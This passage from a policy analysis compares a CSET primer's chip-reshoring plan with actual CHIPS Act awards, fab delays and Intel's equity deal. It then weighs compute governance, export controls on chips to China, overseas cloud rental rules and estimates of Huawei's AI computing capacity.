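The legacy row also makes the match look closer than it is, because the government's category is broader than Hunt's. It includes a Texas Instruments fab in Utah that will make analog and embedded chips at 28 to 65 nm, according to NIST's *CHIPS for America Awards*. Legacy chips are the lowest priority, but they could be the next to run short. TSMC reportedly plans to cut its production of older chips to make room for advanced ones, and other large chipmakers have signaled similar cuts.

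The division by company is further from the plan. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress, and GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025) separates grants from loans:

| Company | Hunt's plan | Grants | Loans | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | One logic fab | $7.9 billion | None | 6 |
| TSMC | Two logic fabs | $6.6 billion | $5 billion | 3 |
| Samsung | One logic fab | $4.7 billion | None | 4 |
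| Micron | Perhaps one DRAM fab | $6.4 billion | None | 5 |

Hunt would have given TSMC half of the logic subsidies. TSMC got 34 percent of the grants to the three logic makers, and Intel got 41 percent. With loans included, TSMC's share rises to 48 percent, but a loan is worth much less than a grant of the same size. Micron's memory grant is within Hunt's range for a single fab but supports several. The Idaho part alone supports two DRAM fabs, according to NIST's *CHIPS Program Office Awards*.

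Awards and tax credits together could cover 40 to 50 percent of a typical reshoring project's cost, at least twice the roughly 20 percent Hunt assumed. The median award covered 14.2 percent, but the law also created a tax credit worth 25 percent of what a company invests, which Congress raised to 35 percent in July 2025. Hunt's model includes no comparable credit.

### Intel's shares and the fabs so far

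In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's award into stock. The government received 9.9 percent of the company, worth $8.9 billion at the time, in exchange for the unpaid part of the award and $3.2 billion from a separate program for secure military chips. In return, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), Commerce also removed all the construction and production milestones that Intel had not yet met. It agreed to treat Intel's six projects as complete once the company had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, which it had already done.

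Taxpayers now own an asset that may gain value, but the contract no longer ties the money to working fabs. Intel has postponed the opening of its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030 and said in July 2025 that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. It was still building there in June 2026.

The deal also makes the program look further along than it is. By April 2026, Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42 percent of the grants it had awarded. Excluding Intel, it had paid out about $5.2 billion of $23.3 billion, or 22 percent.

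By July 2025 Commerce had certified one project as complete, a leading-edge logic fab in Arizona. This was probably TSMC's first Phoenix fab, which was due to start mass production that year. Several of the other large fabs will not produce anything in 2026:

| Fab | Original start | Latest planned start | Reasons for the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, second Phoenix fab | 2026 | 2027 | Uncertain funding, then AI demand |
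| Micron, Clay, New York | 2028 | 2030 | Labor, supplies, environmental review |
| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Too few customers |

TSMC's date slipped to 2028, but the company then moved it up because of demand for AI chips. Samsung also missed the original 2024 start date for its fab in Taylor, Texas.

Hunt wanted American fabs to make 3 nm chips in 2023 and 2 nm chips in 2025. The 2023 date could not be met once Congress took until August 2022 to fund the program, since a fab takes two to four years to build and bring to full capacity. The Commerce Department now projects that the United States will have 20 percent of the world's leading-edge logic manufacturing by 2030. Hunt's target was to meet all of American demand, which would take about 25 percent. If the projection comes true, the country will be most of the way to that target, but several years later than Hunt wanted.

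### Would the companies have built anyway?

If the companies would have built these fabs without help, the subsidies were largely a gift to their shareholders. Hunt believed that the existing plans of Intel, Samsung and TSMC depended on federal money, but wrote that if they did not, the government should save the money for later generations of chips.

The best evidence on the law's effects is about jobs. Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025) estimated that it created 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in the chip industry, well short of the 42,000 the industry's trade association forecast. Brookings' *Employment impacts of the CHIPS Act* (2025) puts the total at 30,000 to 45,000 once indirect jobs are included. One of the economists said in Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight* that the effects appeared before Biden signed the law. The economists think companies were hiring in anticipation of the money.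 The Congressional Research Service dates the start of this to June 2021, when the Senate passed an early version of the bill.

That may be right, but June 2021 was also in the middle of a global chip shortage, which gave companies another reason to hire, so the timing alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

The delays are better evidence that the money mattered. TSMC cited uncertainty about its award when it postponed its second Arizona fab, and GlobalFoundries reportedly waited for the law to pass before submitting construction plans in New York. Companies that did not need the money would have had little reason to wait for it, though they might have delayed to pressure Congress.

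The case is weaker for the later expansions. TSMC and Micron have since raised their planned investments so much that their awards cover less than 4 percent of the total. Awards that small are unlikely to have determined whether the additional fabs went ahead, though the 35 percent tax credit could have. Commerce's six selection criteria for the original fab awards did not include a test of whether a project needed a subsidy to be viable in the United States. Commerce added one in a later competition for suppliers of materials and equipment.

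American capacity grew by only 11 percent in the decade before the law, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which expects it to triple by 2032. The subsidies very likely account for some of this expected growth. But the tripling is still a forecast, and the AI boom would have raised investment even without them.

### What new fabs cannot fix

Kannan and Feldgoise (2022) raised a different objection in *After the CHIPS Act*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. They supported the law but argued that moving fabs would not by itself protect the United States from a crisis in East Asia.

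"Sustaining and Growing the U.S. Semiconductor Advantage" raised concerns about packaging plants, most of which are in the same region as the fabs, and about the smaller suppliers that every fab depends on. Japanese firms, for example, have 90 percent of the photoresist market. The government has partly responded to both concerns. By July 2026, nine of the 49 projects it had funded involved assembly, testing or packaging, and 11 involved materials. But the packaging company Amkor has moved the start of production at its subsidized Arizona plant from 2027 to 2028, and the Commerce Department has canceled or paused the awards in its packaging research program.

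Kannan and Feldgoise also pointed out that bad planning can cause a shortage even when there are enough fabs. Carmakers ran out of chips in 2021 largely because they had canceled their orders when the pandemic began, and by the time they wanted the chips again, the foundries had months of other work. A fab in Ohio would not have helped much if its capacity was already sold. Kannan and Feldgoise suggested that the government regularly bring chipmakers and their customers together to compare forecasts, though they expected companies to resist sharing inventory data.

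They also wanted clearer targets, such as the share of military electronics that the country could still produce during a crisis. Hunt's target of "100 percent of U.S. demand" describes a normal year, and most of the devices he counted are phones, tablets and personal computers. The country could postpone buying many of those during a war over Taiwan, so it would need fewer leading-edge wafers than he calculated. It would need more of the legacy chips he ranked last, which go into vehicles and weapons.

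## What the primer means for governing AI through computing power

The case for keeping advanced chips away from China is largely about AI. In the introduction to CSET's primer, Daniels and Hunt argue that with "unfettered access to advanced chips," China could develop capabilities in AI and other areas that threaten the United States and its allies.

This premise is about access to chips, but the primer uses it to argue for stopping China from producing them. A country with no advanced fabs can still buy chips, smuggle them in or rent time on them abroad. Chinese companies have done all three, so a policy aimed only at production leaves much of the original concern unaddressed.

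The introduction also doesn't specify how much computing power a threatening AI system would need. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which argues that the chip controls are really about AI, training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual chips for AI), and a top model may need millions by 2030. One large smuggling operation would defeat the policy if a threatening system needs only 25,000 chips, but would hardly matter if it needs millions.

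The introduction also doesn't mention using chips to regulate U.S. AI developers. Khan wrote in 2021 that by controlling chip production, democracies could ensure that AI is developed safely and ethically, but controlling who makes the chips does not make an American company careful about what it trains on them.

### Why governments can control computing power

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, took up both of these questions. The authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, were writing about compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring access to computing power. They started from the observation that people can easily copy and share data, algorithms and trained models, but not chips. They gave four reasons why this makes computing power a good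 place for governments to intervene:

- *Detectability.* Training a large model often takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that uses a great deal of electricity, which is hard to hide.
- *Excludability.* Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from someone.
- *Quantifiability.* Computing power is easy to measure, report and verify.
- *Concentrated supply.* A small number of firms dominate chip design, EUV lithography and fabrication.

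CSET's evidence is mainly about concentrated supply. It also bears on excludability, since the Dutch refusal to sell EUV machines to China is a case of exclusion, but the refusal keeps Chinese fabs from buying machines rather than AI developers from using chips. The evidence does not help with detectability, because you can learn little about where chips end up from where they were made. It doesn't help much with quantifiability either, because CSET counts wafers. A 5 nm wafer may hold phone processors or AI chips, so CSET's capacity figures cannot be converted into computing power for AI.

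Sastry and colleagues also considered uses of computing power controls beyond denying chips to a rival. Cloud providers and AI developers could report how much computing power they use for training, and an international registry could track AI chips. Governments could direct computing power toward beneficial projects. Hardware could limit how many chips a developer can link together, or require several parties to approve a risky training run. Most of these measures would work on American developers as well as Chinese ones. Reshoring fabs would add little to them, because the U.S. government can already regulate American chip designers and cloud companies wherever their chips are made.

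The authors disagreed about which of these measures, if any, were desirable. They warned that the measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and they recommended leaving small-scale computing alone. They conceded that their focus on deep learning, which needs far more computing power than some other AI techniques, biases the analysis toward finding that computing power matters. That bias seems reasonable, given how completely deep learning dominates AI. Still, they noted that specialized models can be dangerous without much computing power, and rules for large data centers would miss those models.

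### Whether to sell China finished chips

An earlier CSET brief, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020), connects chip production to chip access, which the primer's introduction does not. Khan and Flynn proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refuse China the tools for making advanced chips, so that it would have to import the chips. The exporting countries would keep selling chips for peaceful commercial uses but refuse the Chinese military and surveillance agencies. If they refused all Chinese buyers, Chinese fabs would gain the customers that foreign chipmakers lost. Khan and Flynn estimated that tool controls would cut China's share of world fab capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, or from 3 to 0.2 percent when capacity is weighted for how advanced the chips are.

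Daniels and Hunt's plan depends on telling peaceful buyers from dangerous ones. That may be possible for a company that makes surveillance cameras, but it is much harder for AI, because a company can train a general-purpose model on commercial chips and the military can use the model later. If the threat is China's overall AI capability, as they suggest, ordinary commercial chip sales add to that threat.

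In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted both chips and chipmaking tools to limit China's ability to "both purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips," as quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Letting China Dominate Legacy Chip Production Would Be a Catastrophic Mistake*. The two restrictions partly work against each other, because a ban on chip sales sends customers to Chinese chipmakers, while a ban on tools limits what those chipmakers can supply.

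Washington later let Nvidia resume some sales. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was necessary to get China to restart shipments of critical materials. This justifies the sales as part of a trade bargain, not as a way to keep China dependent. A 2025 RealClearMarkets opinion article, *Better for China To Be Reliant On Us Than Self-Sufficient*, comes closer to Khan and Flynn's argument. It compares access to chips with access to dollar payments, which the United States can use to reward or punish, and warns that a total ban would speed up Chinese self-sufficiency and leave Washington less able to monitor what China develops.

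CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes the opposite case, about Nvidia's H200 chip. If China bought three million H200s in 2026, it would gain an amount of AI computing power that its own chipmakers could not match before 2028 or 2029. China could use them to build some of the world's largest data centers and catch up with American models.

Much of this dispute depends on what is holding Chinese chipmakers back. If it is a lack of customers, Khan and Flynn's argument works, because each imported chip takes a sale from a Chinese fab. But in 2026 SMIC's fabs were almost full and Chinese chip designers were competing for space in them, so an imported H200 mostly adds to China's total supply of AI chips. That makes CFR's argument stronger, at least in the short run.

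Imports could still slow China down in software. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has been adapting its programs to Huawei's Ascend chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe this as a trade, since DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs and Huawei has no leading AI lab to prove its chips. If DeepSeek could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted, it would have less reason to do this work, although Shan and Patel also mention pressure to build a fully Chinese system. In *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, Hart (2026) reports that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even when licenses are available. If that is true and it lasts, selling China American chips will not keep it dependent on them for long.

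### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent one in another country. The Commerce Department moved to stop this in November 2026. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that overseas data centers serving companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements, because the department sees a high risk that buyers there will divert the chips. The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China.

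Even a well-written rule is of limited use if the government hesitates to enforce it. This rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The Commerce Department had been investigating the company since 2024, and President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to protect relations with China.

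The Associated Press says the rule took effect immediately, on November 16, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives November 19. The later date fits better with providers' 90-day deadline to get a license or cut off access, February 17, 2027. That deadline comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarizes the research firm's findings. The firm counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule. It also concludes from its data that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China itself.

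Making data centers identify their users gives the government what Sastry and colleagues call visibility, and a Senate proposal to track AI chips would give it more. But the rule is aimed at foreign users, so the government learns which Chinese companies are using American chips in Malaysia but nothing new about what American developers are doing.

### How much computing power China has

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the size of one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated how much computing equipment the buildings could power. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

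To compare these with American chips, Cottier and Bye convert both into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance. A 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100. Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent as many as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

| Computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Horinger, 2026 | 81,000 |
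| Horinger, projected for early 2028 | 141,000 |
| All Ascend 910C chips sold by March 2026 | About 690,000 |
| Foreign computing power China rents, 2026 | About 1 million |
| Colossus 2 | About 1.1 million |
| Three million H200s | About 3 million |

The 2028 projection is from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and the rental figure is from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The 910C total is Cottier and Bye's sales estimate multiplied by 0.76, and the Colossus figure is 14 times the Horinger figure. In the last row, an H200 counts as equal to an H100 because the two compute at about the same speed and differ mainly in memory.

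The 7 percent is a rough estimate. Cottier and Bye's 90 percent interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2, and two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. But the gap is too large for these uncertainties to matter much. All the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026 add up to less computing power than Colossus 2 alone.

The estimate is also a good test of Sastry and colleagues' claims. Researchers with commercial satellite images could find the data center and tell which buildings were running without Huawei's help. Measuring it was harder, and the top of their range is almost four times the bottom. Computing power therefore seems to be "easily measured" only when the owner cooperates.

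The rental figure may be the most important one in the table for policy. Chinese companies were renting about 12 times as much computing power abroad as Horinger contains, and ServerNews reported before the November rule that the rented total would reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Counting only the computing power inside China therefore badly understates how much Chinese developers have had available.

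Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to export controls. Comparing two data centers cannot establish that, since Nvidia also had a long head start. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, argue more specifically that the controls limit the main ways Huawei could expand, so it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of DRAM that feed data to an AI processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. It also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two 2028 figures still gives Nvidia about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei.

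Huawei's chips are nevertheless good enough for some commercial work. DeepSeek says its V4.1 Flash model handles substantial customer traffic on Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, the system produced about 138 tokens (word fragments) per second for each output stream. These are DeepSeek's own figures, and most of the input came from a cache, which reduces the computation needed. The code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek is not limited to Huawei's chips.

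This is evidence about running a finished model, which is easier than training one. SemiAnalysis reported earlier that using Huawei chips had delayed training of a DeepSeek model. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* attributes much of the difficulty with Chinese chips to buggy and poorly documented software, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips for at least the next few years. Shan and Patel think DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

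### If China builds its own chip industry

Ball (2025) objects in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that controls on computing power become less effective once China has its own chip industry, because there would be little left to deny it. The same problem affects less restrictive forms of compute governance, because an international registry or a built-in hardware limit only covers chips whose makers take part. Sastry and colleagues had listed this kind of decoupling among the risks of their approach.

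A delay can still be useful. Ball puts the improvement in AI algorithms at about 400 percent a year, so each year a developer needs about a fifth as much computing power for the same result as it did the year before. At that rate, a developer with a fourteenth of a rival's computing power, roughly the ratio of Horinger to Colossus 2, would reach the same result about 20 months later. This estimate is rough because it assumes that both have the same algorithms and use their whole data center for training.

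The actual lag has been shorter. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, put it at three to six months, and thought it was growing to nine as the U.S. government and American AI companies cut off Chinese developers' access to smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of American models' outputs as training data. Those three sources would explain why the developers did better than their domestic hardware suggests. Controls on computing power would not stop them from training on American models' outputs.

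A country whose best models are only slightly behind may still be able to do much less with them, because computing power also limits how many copies it can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025) made this argument while predicting that China would probably match American models that year. The prediction was a little early, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

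How much the delay helps depends on when the most dangerous AI systems arrive. Ball is mainly concerned with the transition to advanced AI, and thinks the period after it may need quite different rules. If the transition comes before 2030, Huawei will probably still be far behind, and his objection will matter less than it first appears. If it takes until the late 2030s, the controls may have stopped working by the time they are most needed, after years of giving Chinese companies a reason to do without American technology.

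Ball would rather oversee the companies that build AI. Under his proposal, developers who chose to meet the safety standards of government-authorized private bodies would be protected from lawsuits over what users do with their models. This would work the same way whoever made the chips and would cover the American developers that the primer's introduction leaves out. A Chinese company that didn't need protection in American courts would have little reason to take part.
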